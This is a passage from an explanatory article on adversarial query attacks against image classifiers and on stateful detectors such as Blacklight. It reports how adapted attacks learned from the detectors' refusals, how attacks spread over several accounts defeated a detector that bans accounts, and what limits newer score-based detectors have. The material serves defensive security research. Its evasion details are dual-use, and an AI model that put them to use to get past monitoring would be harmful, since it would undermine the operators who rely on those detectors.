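Feng and colleagues showed that this is a realistic concern. They adapted six known attacks to four detectors, including Blacklight, using the detectors' refusals to learn which queries they treated as similar. For every detector and benchmark tested, at least one adapted attack succeeded on 99% or more of the inputs. Without the adaptations, none of the six attacks ever succeeded against Blacklight in their tests.

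The same experiments give some of the best evidence on whether hidden scores and monitoring work better together. The table shows adapted attacks with a budget of 100,000 queries against classifiers protected by Blacklight. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks. CelebA-HQ is a collection of celebrity faces. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its random changes from a smaller set of patterns, and SurFree is a label-only attack that searches for directions in which the boundary is closer.

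| Attack | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, targeted | Scores | 99%, 1,540 | 100%, 7,719 | 100%, 10,551 |
| QEBA, targeted | Label | 98%, 1,294 | 93%, 8,931 | 50%, 37,924 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | Label | 82%, 1,615 | 77%, 31,512 | 50%, 27,620 |
| Square Attack, untargeted | Scores | 93%, 218 | 96%, 211 | 84%, 173 |
| SurFree, untargeted | Label | 81%, 145 | 98%, 167 | 93%, 1,006 |

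On ImageNet, targeted attackers who saw only labels succeeded half as often as those who saw scores, and their successful attacks took about three times as many queries. On CIFAR-10, hiding the scores made almost no difference to the best targeted attack. Hiding scores didn't reliably stop untargeted attacks either, since the label-only SurFree succeeded more often than the score-based Square Attack on two of the three benchmarks. These comparisons are approximate because the score-based attacks limited the change to each pixel value, while the label-only attacks limited the overall size of the change.

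Making Blacklight stricter helped only a little. One stricter setting raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every adapted attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Attacks did need more queries against Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, for example, the NES attack needed about 1,500, compared with about 900 on an undefended classifier. But Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would cost only $1 to $18 at commercial prices.

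They also attacked the 2019 detector, which bans accounts. Ordinary attacks spread over several accounts defeated it on CIFAR-10. Square Attack needed an average of two accounts and SurFree three, while the targeted attacks needed 18 with scores and 19 to 21 with labels. If the scores had been hidden, the attacker would therefore have needed only a few more accounts. Identity checks could matter more, since 20 verified identities are much harder to obtain than 20 email addresses.

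### Detectors that use the hidden scores

Newer detectors try to recognise the pattern of a whole attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing each query with earlier ones individually, as *Blacklight* and similar systems do, is prone to false alarms and weak against adaptive attackers. *AdvQDet* (2024) instead trains an image model to recognise different alterations of the same picture, and reports that this method withstands three types of adaptive attack.

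Lee and colleagues detect attacks using the classifier's scores, which the operator still has even if customers see only labels. Their detector first groups similar queries, using a looser similarity test than Blacklight's. Within each group, it tracks the score of the label given to the first image. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so this score tends to drift. Among similar but harmless images, it should mostly vary at random. The detector distinguishes the two cases with a statistical test for correlation between successive scores.

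In the ImageNet test, 42% of the queries Blacklight flagged were harmless. The new detector reduced that share to 6% and caught all or nearly all of the attack queries. In a second test, it raised no false alarms on 100 sequences of successive camera stills. The score could still drift when a scene changes steadily, as at dusk, so an operator whose customers submit camera images should test for this.

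Lee and colleagues report that their detector also resists the adaptive attacks from 2023. But it tests the scores only after at least 15 similar queries, and on average it identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Many untargeted attacks need fewer queries than that and could finish before it detects them. Targeted label-only attacks usually take thousands of queries, which would leave plenty of time to detect them.
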